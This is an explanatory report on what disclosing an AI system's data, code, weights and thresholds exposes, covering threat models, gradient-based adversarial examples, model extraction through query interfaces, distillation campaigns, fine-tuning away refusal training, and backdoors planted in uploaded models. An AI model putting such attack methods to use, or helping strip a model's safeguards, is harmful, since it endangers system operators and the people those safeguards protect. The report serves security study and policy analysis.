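# Security and privacy limits on disclosing AI systems

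## What are the parts of an AI system, and to whom can they be disclosed?

Disclosing an AI system means giving someone outside the organisation that built or runs it information about one or more of its parts. These parts include the data the system learned from, the code that runs it, the numbers it learned in training, the rules that turn its output into a decision, and the records of how well it works. The recipient may be the general public, a person about whom the system helped make a decision, or an official with a duty to inspect it. Developers and governments often withhold some of this information, commonly arguing that knowing how a system works would help people attack or outwit it, and that its data may contain private facts about individuals. Whether either argument holds depends a good deal on which part would be disclosed and to whom.

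### The parts of two systems

A tax-fraud classifier scores taxpayers by how likely each is to have cheated, so that inspectors can choose whom to audit. At least 18 of the 27 EU member states have tax administrations that regularly use machine learning, according to Hadwick, in *Breaking the Fiscal Omerta*, and all 18 use it to score risk. To build such a classifier, an administration starts with past cases that it has already labelled as fraudulent or compliant. In a simple version the score is

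s = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

where each x is a fact about the taxpayer (a feature), each w is a number that sets how much that fact counts (a weight), and f squeezes the sum into a fixed range such as 0 to 1. When the score for a known case comes out wrong, the training program adjusts the weights and tries again. The administration then applies the finished model to people whose honesty it does not know, and might audit everyone who scores above some threshold.

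A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, also learns weights from examples, but it has far more of them and uses them to turn a piece of text into probabilities for what comes next. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, sorts the parts of such a model into datasets, code and weights. The datasets can include text for the first long round of training, worked examples for later adjustment (fine-tuning), a record of which answers people preferred, and material for testing. The code includes separate programs for cleaning the data, training the model and running it. The weights come in several versions, including compressed copies and snapshots saved partway through training.

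Someone who holds the training data can search it for errors and under-represented groups, and with enough computing power can train a similar model. In the tax case, that person can also read real people's financial histories. Companies that build general-purpose models disclose little about their data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on what they make public, gave them an average of 15% for data properties, the lowest of any area it covers.

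Code is the set of instructions, and architecture is the layout of the model, such as how many layers of calculation it has and how they connect. Someone with access to these can look for mistakes in how the developer prepared the data or trained the model. But code alone will not reproduce the trained model's answers, because the results of training are stored in the weights.

A person who has both the weights and the code can run the model privately and alter it by further training. *When Openness Fails* (2025) observes that even when a licence permits anyone to modify a model, fine-tuning takes more computing power than most individuals can afford. The term "open source" tends to blur the difference between releasing weights and releasing everything. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) distinguishes fully open source systems, which include their training data, from open-weight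 models, which include the weights and the code to run them but not the data. According to *The Model Openness Framework* (2024), developers falsely promote weights-only releases as open source.

Features and thresholds matter most for systems that make decisions about people. A taxpayer who knew the ones used to select returns for audit could work out before filing whether a return would be selected. A language model has no short list of features to publish because it learns its own from text. However, the filters that developers add to catch dangerous requests do have thresholds.

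Outputs are the system's scores or answers, and explanations give reasons for them. A taxpayer with an explanation can dispute an audit based on a mistake. A researcher with many outputs can compare how the system treats different groups without seeing inside it.

Usage data is what a system takes in and records once it is in service. For the tax classifier, this means each year's returns. For a language model, *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) lists logs, prompts, the document stores that the model consults, and traces of an AI agent's tool calls. The holder is often a business that deploys another company's model and doesn't have its weights or training data. Investigators can use these records to reconstruct what a system did before an accident, but the records also show what its users typed.

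Test results and documentation cover things such as error rates, known failures and intended uses. They let a reader judge whether a system is fit for its job, and can also show where it does badly.

### Levels of access and threat models

People can learn about a system without taking a copy of its files. With black-box access, they can only send a model inputs and observe its outputs, as any chatbot user does. White-box access also lets them see the model's internals, including its weights. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) includes in white-box access the model's intermediate calculations, the ability to fine-tune it, and its gradients, which show how small changes would affect the result. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets all of this access.

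Grey-box access lies between black-box and white-box access, but sources define it differently. For Charnock and colleagues, it means a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* uses the term for access to logs and prompts but not internals. Sources also differ on whether white-box access includes training data. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), assumes that a white-box attacker knows the training data, whereas *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts training data, source code and logs in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access. A regulator promised white-box access would therefore need to ask whether it includes the data.

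Operators who let the public use a system have already disclosed something about it, even if they allow only black-box access. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, describe companies resisting auditors' requests for deeper access because of trade secrets and privacy, but also point out that outsiders have used ordinary query access to work out characteristics of a model and to extract training data.

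Whether an exposure is dangerous depends on the threat model, a description of the attackers a system is meant to withstand, including what they know and can do. NIST classifies attacks on predictive systems by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. An attacker may want to disrupt the service, force wrong results, or extract confidential information. NIST calls the last goal "privacy compromise", a term that covers a model's weights and architecture as well as personal data. Capabilities include controlling some of the training data, changing the inputs or source code, and sending queries. Knowledge ranges from full (white-box) to minimal (black-box). NIST treats white-box attacks as a worst-case test and calls black-box attacks the most practical, because they need only the interfaces open to normal users.

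A tax evader who wants a low score from the tax office's classifier controls only what goes on one return and probably cannot query the classifier. A thief who wants other people's financial records needs different means, so a measure that stops the evader may do nothing to stop the thief. Knowing how a system works is also different from controlling it. Publishing the classifier's weights does not let readers change the copy that the tax office runs, though it may help them design a return that gets past it.

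### What to disclose, and to whom

Most discussion of disclosure for systems that judge people goes back to *Transparent Predictions* (2013), in which the legal scholar Tal Zarsky examined how governments predict unlawful behaviour, chiefly in tax collection and law enforcement. Zarsky noted in a column for Communications of the ACM that the US government receives more than 100 million tax returns a year, and that computers select the very few that officials audit. *Transparent Predictions* divides prediction into stages, and Danaher (2014) explains in *Big Data, Predictive Algorithms and the Virtues of Transparency (Part One)* what openness would involve at each. At the collection stage, it would tell taxpayers which of their financial details the revenue service gathers. At the analysis stage, it might mean releasing source code or designing a model that ordinary people can follow. At the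 usage stage, it would reveal what officials do with a prediction and how often the prediction is wrong.

Four years later, the philosopher Paul de Laat took up this division in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data* (de Laat, 2017). He calls the phases data collection, model construction and model use, and pairs them with three possible recipients: oversight bodies, affected individuals and the public at large. Oversight bodies might be branches of government, expert panels or a dedicated agency for algorithms. On this account, anyone demanding transparency has to specify what should be disclosed and to whom. *Towards Transparency by Design for Artificial Intelligence* (Felzmann, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues, 2020) treats transparency as a relation between discloser and recipient, which fails if the recipient cannot interpret the material. For example, most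 people scored by a tax classifier would learn very little from its source code, though an auditor with a technical staff would learn a lot.

de Laat begins from the position that everything should be open to everyone, then tests it against four objections.

- **Privacy.** Once the public can inspect a training set, people may divert it to other purposes, as data brokers already do with personal records. de Laat would let individuals see their own entries but reserve whole datasets for oversight bodies.
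- **Perverse effects.** People who learn which signs a model looks for may avoid them, which is known as gaming. Publishing a model that uses traits such as race or religion can also stigmatize whole groups.
- **Competition.** Companies regard their algorithms as property, and public agencies often buy software from them, so the objection reaches well into government.
- **Inherent opacity.** Many models combine hundreds of decision trees or pass their inputs through layers of weights, and even experts cannot say why a particular result came out. Disclosure might then explain very little.

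These objections do not apply to every algorithm. De Laat contrasts predictive models with the simple formulas that rank hotels from guests' reviews. The reviews are meant for the public, the arithmetic is easy to follow, and a hotel owner who learns that cleanliness counts has a reason to clean the rooms. A sign of tax fraud, however, only correlates with the fraud. If large charitable donations are a warning sign, someone can stop donating and continue to cheat on their taxes.

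For predictive models, de Laat concludes that normally only oversight bodies should see everything, while affected individuals should get a full explanation of decisions that concern them. The objections to disclosure support this conclusion to different degrees. Privacy and gaming are reasons to keep material from the public. The competition argument is more a concession to business than a principle, since de Laat accepts that firms can prosper while being open and mainly doubts that many will agree to try. Opacity means only that disclosure may do less good than people hope, and de Laat responds by favouring interpretable models. If designers learn to make models that are both intelligible and hard to manipulate, de Laat would open them to the public.

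### Do internals bring attack and data bring privacy loss?

This literature repeatedly links different dangers to different parts of an AI system. *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* (Mei, Saxon and colleagues, 2023), a survey of transparency research, discusses privacy mainly under the heading of data, and warns under that of systems that attackers can use information about how a system functions.

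There is a good case for this division, because disclosing a model's internals and disclosing its training records harm different parties and call for different precautions. The internals fully determine how the model turns inputs into outputs, so anyone who has them can try thousands of inputs on a private computer, unseen by the operator, until one succeeds. Training records reveal much less about the model's behavior, because two developers can build quite different models from the same files. But the records describe people, and a taxpayer whose finances become public is harmed even if nobody attacks the classifier. The tax office can replace a leaked threshold, but it cannot undo that harm. If the division is sound, a government could decide part by part what to disclose. For example, it could publish a fraud model's error rates and code while sealing the taxpayers' records and keeping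 the thresholds secret.

Sanderson, Douglas and Lu (2023) write in *Implementing Responsible AI* that details of a system's architecture, training procedure and datasets can help outsiders both to re-identify individuals and to mount targeted attacks, so neither danger is confined to one part of the system. They also note that critics in software security deride reliance on hidden designs as "security through obscurity". Their article compiles tensions described in other research, so it shows that the dangers can overlap but does not measure how often they do.

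Zarsky and de Laat have a more basic disagreement about whether the phases can be treated separately. Zarsky matches particular reasons for openness to particular phases. This is attractive because, in Danaher's account of the argument, many people would want to know which personal details feed an audit and could shame officials over them, but few could assess the analysis. The risks also seem to vary by phase. In a companion essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Danaher reports Zarsky's view that a vast dataset is of little use to an individual evader and source code helps only those with technical skill, while the list of warning signs would help an evader most.

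de Laat calls this stage-by-stage matching "a futile exercise" for machine learning. Nobody can explain what a risk profile means without explaining how the developer built it, and that explanation leads back to the data. If the staff who labelled past university applicants as fit or unfit were prejudiced against women, a model trained on those labels will carry the prejudice forward, and an inspector who sees only the model may not discover where it came from. This is a strong point about what an inspector needs. It does not settle whether the harms are equally entangled, since an evader may need only the warning signs and a data thief only the records. That depends partly on how much a finished model gives away about its training data, which is a technical question. If the parts do separate, the usual view of their risks and benefits looks like this:

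| Part | Main risk of disclosure | Main benefit of disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Exposes private facts about the people in it | Lets others find errors and bias at the source |
| Code and architecture | Helps attackers and competitors understand the design | Lets others check the method and find mistakes |
| Weights | Let anyone run, alter and probe the model out of sight | Allow independent testing and reuse |
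| Features and thresholds | Help people avoid detection | Show what counts in a decision and whether it should |
| Outputs and explanations | Give clues to the model's workings | Let affected people contest decisions |
| Usage data | Exposes what users typed or submitted | Lets investigators reconstruct what happened |
| Test results and documentation | Point attackers to weak spots | Show whether the system works, and for whom |

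## What can an attacker do with a model's inner workings?

An attacker who has a model's weights can calculate how to change its answer instead of guessing. This is easy for a simple tax classifier whose score is a weighted sum, because each weight shows how far and in which direction the score moves when its feature changes. A deep network passes its inputs through many layers, so the influence of one input depends on the others, and the attacker can't read it directly from the weights. But the attacker can use the weights to compute the gradient, which is the full set of these influences. Developers use the same kind of calculation to adjust weights during training, and it takes about as long as running the model a few times.

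### How the gradient helps

Suppose a linear classifier has 1,000 features, all on a similar scale, with weights of size 0.01, some positive and some negative. An attacker who knows the weights raises every feature that has a positive weight by 0.05 and lowers every feature that has a negative weight by 0.05. Each change adds 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 to the score. Another attacker makes changes of the same size but picks the directions at random, so most of them cancel out. The average shift is then zero, and its typical size grows only with the square root of the number of features:

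with the weights: 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.5

at random: √1,000 × 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.016

Knowing the weights makes the same small changes about 32 times as effective. The advantage would be about threefold with only 10 features, and nearly 400-fold with the roughly 150,000 numbers in a small colour photograph.

In the tax case, suppose the office passes the weighted sum through the usual S-shaped (logistic) function to get a final score, and audits everyone who scores above 0.5. A taxpayer with a sum of 0.4 scores 0.60 and would be audited. Making all thousand changes in the direction that lowers the score brings the sum to −0.1 and the final score to 0.48, while random changes leave the final score at about 0.60. But few taxpayers can alter a thousand facts about themselves. Someone who can alter only 20 lowers the sum by 0.01, which isn't enough to avoid the audit.

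Images suit this attack better, because whoever controls the file controls every pixel. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used this arithmetic to explain why tiny changes fool image classifiers. They also built a one-step attack that uses the gradient to shift every pixel in the direction that should most increase the model's error. On a logistic model that tells handwritten 3s from 7s, the attack raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. A more complex network misread 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. These tests shifted each pixel by a quarter of the range from black to white, which left the digits readable. They also changed the label that GoogLeNet, a photo classifier, gave an image, using a shift no bigger than the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record.

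Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly around any given input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption and found it false, because the networks were less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions. So the sum of 0.5, which is exact for a linear classifier, is only a rough guide to a deep network. The error rates do not depend on which explanation is right.

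Text is harder for an attacker to work with because they can't change a word by a small amount such as 0.05. With a language model, they can use the gradient only to find substitutions worth trying, which they then have to test.

Developers also use the gradient for defence. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on both ordinary and altered digits, and its error rate on altered digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, though it still assigned high confidence to the errors it made on them. Outside researchers can do this kind of work directly on a model only if they have its weights.

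### Attacking without the weights

Keeping the weights secret makes these attacks harder but doesn't rule them out. Hintersdorf, Struppek and Kersting point out in *Balancing Transparency and Risk*, an overview of the dangers of open-source models, that attackers need only the model's probabilities, or even only its final label. They can effectively estimate the gradient by submitting many slightly different inputs and observing how the outputs change.

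An attacker can also find or train a substitute model that does a similar job, use its weights to design a misleading input, and hope that the input also fools the target. This is called a transfer attack, and it can work because models that learned the same task from similar data often make similar mistakes.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested whether inputs designed to fool one digit reader would also fool another, using an ordinary network and one they had hardened by training it on altered digits. Inputs designed with the hardened network's weights fooled the ordinary network 40.9% of the time, compared with 89.4% for inputs designed with its own weights. Inputs designed with the ordinary network's weights fooled the hardened network 19.6% of the time, compared with 17.9% for inputs designed with its own. Having the target's weights therefore made this one-step attack much more effective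 against the ordinary network but gave no advantage against the hardened one, though a more elaborate attack might have made better use of them. The two networks were also closely related and trained on the same digits, which should make transfer easier than it would be against an unfamiliar commercial system.

Many companies build products on models with published weights, so an attacker can prepare an input on a private copy of the underlying model before sending anything to the product.

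If no suitable substitute exists, an attacker may be able to make one from the target's answers, which researchers call model extraction. For a simple model this is school algebra. Suppose the tax classifier returned an exact probability p for any set of facts that someone submitted. Undoing the logistic function gives

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

The attacker chose the x values and has seen p, so the only unknowns are the d weights and the constant b. Each answer gives one equation, and d + 1 independent equations are enough to solve for them all. For a model with 1,000 features, the attacker needs 1,001 queries.

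Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, copied models hosted on commercial services that let customers train models and query them over the internet. They trained the "victim" models through their own accounts, then attacked them through the ordinary query interface. On Amazon's service, they copied two logistic models with 650 and 1,485 queries, the first in 70 seconds. On another service, BigML, they copied two decision trees with 1,150 and 4,013 queries. A tree has no single equation to solve, but the confidence scores it returned helped show which branch an input had followed. All four copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. BigML charged between 10 cents and $5 per 1,000 queries, depending on the subscription, so the largest of these attacks would have cost at most about $20.

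An operator can make a model harder to copy by returning only a label, such as "audit" or "no audit", without a probability. Tramèr and colleagues still made copies that matched the originals on more than 99% of inputs, but they needed up to 100 times as many queries. The extra queries are a serious obstacle if the operator counts queries and cuts off heavy users. A tax office is even better protected, because a taxpayer who files one return a year learns at most whether that return led to an audit.

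Large language models are much harder to copy exactly. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered only the last layer of such models. This layer turns the few thousand numbers that represent the text so far into a score for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), of which there may be 100,000. If those scores depend on only 2,048 numbers, for example, they can vary in only 2,048 independent ways, no matter how many prompts the attacker sends. Counting those ways reveals the model's width, the number of values it passes to its last layer. With more algebra, the attacker can recover the layer itself, apart from an unknown mixing of its columns.

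Carlini and colleagues first tested the method on open-weight models, where they could check the results. They estimated a width of 2,047 for a model whose true width was 2,048. With OpenAI's approval, they then extracted the last layer of two of its older models, ada and babbage, for under $20. They found the width of the larger gpt-3.5-turbo for under $200 and estimated that extracting its whole last layer would cost under $2,000.

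A model's width is a clue to its total size, which leading developers had begun to keep secret, but knowing the width is far from enough to copy the model. The methods that copy small networks exactly require changing inputs by tiny amounts, which isn't possible with words, and they can't handle the components or scale of a production language model. OpenAI and Google also changed their interfaces after hearing about the attack, to make it harder or more expensive.

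### Copying abilities instead of weights

A competitor rarely needs a model's exact weights. It can collect the answers of a strong model (the teacher) and train its own model (the student) to imitate them, a method called distillation. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions for customers. The student's weights differ from the teacher's, but whoever trained the student has all of its weights and can use them for anything described above, including as a stand-in for the teacher when developing attacks on it.

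Answers that include the teacher's reasoning can be especially useful. *The Distillation Game* (2026) describes training Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, on answers from three commercial models made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The test was GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems:

| Training the student received | Score on GSM8K | Score on MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76% | 1.01% |
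| Questions and final answers only | 3.43% | 11.25% |
| Reasoning from Google's model | 51.75% | 12.09% |
| Reasoning from Anthropic's model | 53.57% | 16.33% |
| Reasoning from OpenAI's model | 54.78% | 14.83% |

The gain on GSM8K is very large, but on MATH, a harder set of problems, reasoning added only about one to five percentage points over final answers alone. The student also started below 1%, which suggests that it did not yet know how to lay out an answer, so some of the gain may come from learning the format rather than the maths.

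In 2026, American developers complained that Chinese rivals were distilling their models on a large scale. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described campaigns by seven labs based in China and attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026) reported a similar complaint by OpenAI against Moonshot.

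Three US security agencies supported the developers in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns…* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). They named six companies and described distillation as the core of those companies' development strategy. They also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the true cost of the data obtained by distillation.

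China's government denies this. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, the ministry responded to US threats of sanctions by saying that the accusations lacked any evidence and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. The dispute centred on Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model that Moonshot released in July 2026. CyberScoop reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, gave no details of how the government had learned that K3 was distilled from an Anthropic model. Anthropic did describe some of its grounds for attributing distillation campaigns, such as account metadata that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

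Even if the attributions are right, the number of exchanges measures how much a lab collected, not how much its model improved. The cleanest test would be to train K3 with and without Claude's answers, which only Moonshot can do. The small-model experiments make it plausible that the benefit was large, especially for reasoning, but the results on MATH suggest that the gain may not be the same everywhere.

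Distillation works the same way whether or not the teacher model's owner consents. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), the US administration treats small-scale or authorised distillation as a normal part of AI development, and industrial-scale copying through fraudulent accounts or in breach of a company's terms as theft. Because that distinction concerns how someone got the teacher's answers, it doesn't help an engineer tell from the student's weights whether the copying was legitimate.

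A distilled copy may also lack the teacher's safeguards. Anthropic reported from its own research that a model distilled from a frontier model can help people achieve dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the training exchanges contain little about those subjects. Anthropic's explanation is that the copy gains general reasoning ability, which applies to many tasks, but not the safeguards around Claude. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping rivals from copying its product, so independent tests would be valuable. The mechanism is plausible, because a student trained on maths and programming answers gets better at both but sees few examples of a teacher refusing a dangerous request.

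Developers can make copying harder by changing what users see. Claude now shows a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text. *The Distillation Game* found that student models learn less from summaries than from full reasoning, but still benefit. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) tests a stronger measure, in which the teacher model reasons normally and a second step then rewrites its reasoning to make it less useful for training. Two capable open-weight students did worse after training on the rewritten text. Instructing the teacher to write unhelpful reasoning from the start hardly worked, and students still came within 3% of the accuracy they reached with normal reasoning.

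A developer can also mark its model's text with a statistical pattern, known as a watermark, and later look for traces of it in a suspected copy of the model. *Watermark Basins* (2026) found that models trained on watermarked reasoning did as well on maths tests as a model trained on unmarked reasoning. A watermark could therefore help prove that copying took place, but it won't reduce what the copier gains.

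These defences also limit disclosure. When a developer hides or rewrites a model's reasoning, users have less information for checking how the model reached its answer. The US agencies recommend subtly altering the responses sent to suspected distillers, and a researcher who sends thousands of similar queries for an audit could easily look like one.

Restricting access has had some effect, but copying has continued by other routes. Anthropic reported that Zhipu, another Chinese developer, gave up trying to distil cyber skills from Anthropic's Fable model because of its safeguards, and switched to an older Claude model and a rival company's model whose safeguards Zhipu judged weaker. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it linked to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

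### When anyone can download the weights

All these responses work only while the developer controls access to the model. OpenAI and Google could change their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues warned them, and Anthropic can ban accounts. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up these options for that model. It can take down the download page or issue a safer version, but people who have copies can keep using them, even if the model later proves useful for something dangerous. Nor can the developer recall any private information the model has memorized, which, as Hintersdorf and colleagues note, stays in the weights even after someone deletes the original from the web.

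People with the weights can also remove safeguards. The operator of a hosted language model usually runs separate filters over requests and answers, and the developer trains the model to refuse certain requests. Someone who runs the model privately can leave out the filters. The tendency to refuse is part of the weights, but developers usually add it in a fairly short round of training after the model has learned most of what it knows. An attacker can reverse it with further training on examples of compliance, without having to teach the model the dangerous knowledge again. One person with the skill and computing power to do this can post an altered copy for everyone else to use.

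One response is to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about biological threats from the training data and trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each from scratch. They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on up to 300 million tokens of such text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models protected by existing methods applied after the main training. The researchers observed no loss of unrelated abilities.

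Filtering has limits, though. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for instance through a search tool. An attacker with more data and computing power could also continue the training for longer. And filtering works better for specialised facts than for general skills. A developer can drop papers on a particular pathogen, but the ability to find flaws in software is useful for both defending and attacking computers, and removing it would make the model worse at ordinary programming. Anthropic's finding that distilled models gained dangerous abilities from exchanges mostly about other things is also some reason for caution. It isn't direct evidence against filtering, because those models may already have learned the relevant facts in earlier training.

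An attacker can also change a model to harm the people who use it. Sites such as Hugging Face let anyone upload weights, so a malicious uploader can offer a version with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Hintersdorf and colleagues describe text-to-image models in which a single character could trigger such behaviour. A backdoored model works normally on other inputs, so ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the change. An attacker without the finished weights can sometimes plant a backdoor through the training data instead, and for many applications manipulating less than 10% of that data is enough.

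Open weights also help people find these problems. Researchers can search a downloaded model for backdoors, compute its gradients and test new defences, and the developer cannot change the model or withdraw access during the work. Much of the evidence above depends on such models. Carlini and colleagues needed them to check that their extraction method gave correct answers, and both the rewriting and the watermarking experiments used them as student models. Full access also makes it easier to detect whether a model learned from particular records, which is a privacy risk but can help people whose work or data a company used without permission. Hintersdorf and colleagues give the example of Getty Images, which accused Stability AI of training an image generator on its photographs without a licence.

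How much defenders gain depends partly on whether they can act on what they find. When researchers report a weakness in a hosted model, the operator can fix it for every user at once. Anyone can publish a repaired version of an open-weight model, but each person running the old version has to choose to replace it, and an attacker has no reason to do so.

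## When does keeping a system's workings secret protect it?

Auguste Kerckhoffs's *La cryptographie militaire* (1883) set out six principles for ciphers that an army could use over the telegraph. One is that the system should not depend on secrecy, so it causes no trouble if the enemy steals it. The correspondents keep only the key secret, a short piece of information that they can remember without notes and change when they need to. Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, later expressed the same idea more bluntly as "the enemy knows the system being used."

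A key makes a better secret than a method for two reasons, according to CITP Blog's *Security by Obscurity*. First, people can use different keys at different times and places, so a stolen key exposes only some of their messages, whereas changing the whole method is hard. Second, they can calculate how long a random key would take to guess, but not how long an attacker would take to work out a secret method. A key of 128 random bits has 2¹²⁸ possible values, and an attacker who tried a trillion every second would need about ten billion billion years to try them all.

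Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, explain why engineers distrust defences that rely on a hidden design, but concede that the intuition behind them is technically correct. If an engineer builds the best available protections into a system and then keeps the design private, attackers may have to work out how the system works before they can find a weakness. Hall and colleagues object to relying on that extra step. Hiding a flaw doesn't remove it, and an operator who believes nobody can see inside has less reason to look for flaws. Secrecy also keeps out people who would have reported them.

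The US standards agency NIST runs public contests for new cryptographic methods, in which entrants must publish their full designs and researchers try to break them. Many companies pay outsiders who report flaws. Even finders who oppose security through obscurity usually tell the developer privately and publish after a delay, so that users can install a fix before attackers read about the flaw.

Hall and colleagues cite security expert Bruce Schneier's warning that open code is safer only if people study it and developers fix bugs promptly. If a tax office published its fraud classifier's code, a few academics might study it, but many more tax evaders might do so too.

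### When attackers can try again

Peter Swire, a law professor who had been the Clinton administration's chief counsellor for privacy, tried to explain why programmers favour openness while soldiers say that loose lips sink ships. In a 2004 article that Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises, Swire considers separately how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. This gives four cases:

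| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

Disclosure is worthwhile in the open-source case and harmful in the military one. Information sharing is harder to judge. A bank that warns other banks about a new kind of fraud helps them block it, but if the warning leaks, the fraudsters learn that someone has noticed. Publishing something already public, such as a street map, makes little difference to attackers or defenders.

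Whether secrecy protects a system depends largely on how often an attacker can try. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, an earlier draft of Swire's theory, gives the example of a pit covered with leaves. A trespasser who doesn't know about the pit may well fall in, but one who survives will walk around it next time and may tell others where it is. Secrecy therefore protects best against a first attack. The defender can regain some of that protection by filling in old pits and digging new ones at random, so that what attackers have learned no longer helps them.

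On the Full Disclosure mailing list, Swire explained that computer security often differs from physical security because attackers make many attempts, learn from each one and communicate with one another. An attacker can buy a copy of a popular program and attack it at home all day. A burglar, by contrast, can walk past a hidden camera many times without learning that it is there. The 2004 article has a variable, L, for how much an attacker learns from each attack. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) identifies surveillance as an area where secrecy helps the defender a great deal.

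Whether secrecy helps also depends on who the defenders are. An army can privately warn people whose identity it has checked and order them to act. The maker of a program that millions of people run has no private way to reach them all and can't order anyone to install a fix, so warning users often means telling attackers too.

### What changes with AI

A public chatbot is more like the popular program than the camera. Anyone can send it thousands of requests, see at once which ones get through, and post those online. Keeping the design of its filters secret may delay this, but each attempt reveals a little more about how they work. Someone who files one return a year learns much less about a tax classifier, although accountants who prepare thousands of returns could learn more by comparing the outcomes.

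Neither system has anything quite like a key. A model's weights are secret, like a key, but replacing them means retraining the model, which is expensive if the model is large. Retraining may not help much either, because an input that fooled the old model might well fool the new one, whereas changing a key makes the old one useless.

Some parts of an AI system are more like keys. A tax office can change a threshold overnight, or decide at random which of the flagged returns to audit. In *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, the legal scholars Cofone and Strandburg (2019) quote an account of the discussion site Reddit, which published nearly all of its code but withheld the "vote fuzzing" code so that automated accounts could not use the rest to manipulate its rankings.

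Models are also harder to repair than ordinary software. A programmer who learns of a software bug can often find and correct the faulty line, but there is no such line to correct when an altered image fools a classifier. Retraining is only a partial cure, and it does not fix copies of the weights that other people have already downloaded. Hall and colleagues mention a suggestion that AI may resemble biosecurity more than computer security because weaknesses in the human body are also difficult to patch. In Swire's terms, disclosing a weakness in a model may help attackers as much as it would with ordinary software, but help defenders less. Disclosure still has some value, since a hospital that learns of the weakness can stop using the model or have a person check its results.

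Hall and colleagues identify another difference for which they know of no good parallel in security research. AI developers train and judge their systems by metrics, numbers that stand in for what they want. Goodhart's law, an adage from economics, holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. Suppose a regulator publishes the exact questions it will use to test whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice. A developer could train the chatbot to refuse those questions and do nothing about similar ones. The test would then be a less accurate measure of the chatbot's safety, whereas a cipher hides messages just as well after it is published.

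An outsider who can't see what a system optimises may be unable to tell whether it is biased, so Hall and colleagues don't conclude that metrics should stay secret. In the chatbot example, the regulator could publish what the test covers, how it scores answers and some sample questions, but withhold the actual questions until it retires them.

### What does it cost to reveal a defence?

Hall and colleagues argue from the history of computer security. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) instead measured what attackers gain from learning whether a developer has hardened an image classifier against altered images. They called hardened models "defended" and the rest "undefended".

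One study used 181 models to test nine transfer attacks, each prepared on a substitute model without any trial queries to the target. Some of the models sorted tiny pictures into 10 classes (the CIFAR-10 dataset), and others sorted photographs into 1,000 (ImageNet). On average, attacks worked better when the substitute and the target were both defended or both undefended. An attacker would therefore benefit from knowing whether the target is defended.

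Fenaux and colleagues treated this as a game in which the attacker wants the target to make as many mistakes as possible and the defender wants as few as possible. For an attack called VNI-FGSM on ImageNet, the target misclassified these percentages of images:

| Attacker's substitute | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| Defended | 34.84 | 36.41 |

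The figures include images that the target would have got wrong anyway. Without any attack, undefended models misclassified 24.22% and defended models 28.34%.

If the defender always uses a defended model, the attacker will use a defended substitute and get 36.41. The defender can do slightly better by secretly using an undefended model some of the time, because an attacker who has prepared for a defended one then gets only 34.84. But if the defender does this too often, the attacker will switch to an undefended substitute and try for 58.16. The best mixture leaves the attacker with nothing to gain from either choice. If q is the share of the time that the defender uses an undefended model, then

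58.16q + 30.01(1 − q) = 34.84q + 36.41(1 − q)

23.32q = 6.40(1 − q)

q = 6.40 / 29.72 ≈ 0.2153

So the defender should use an undefended model 21.53% of the time. The attacker's expected result is then the same with either substitute:

34.84 × 0.2153 + 36.41 × 0.7847 ≈ 36.07

The same reasoning applied to the attacker's choice shows that the attacker should use an undefended substitute 5.28% of the time.

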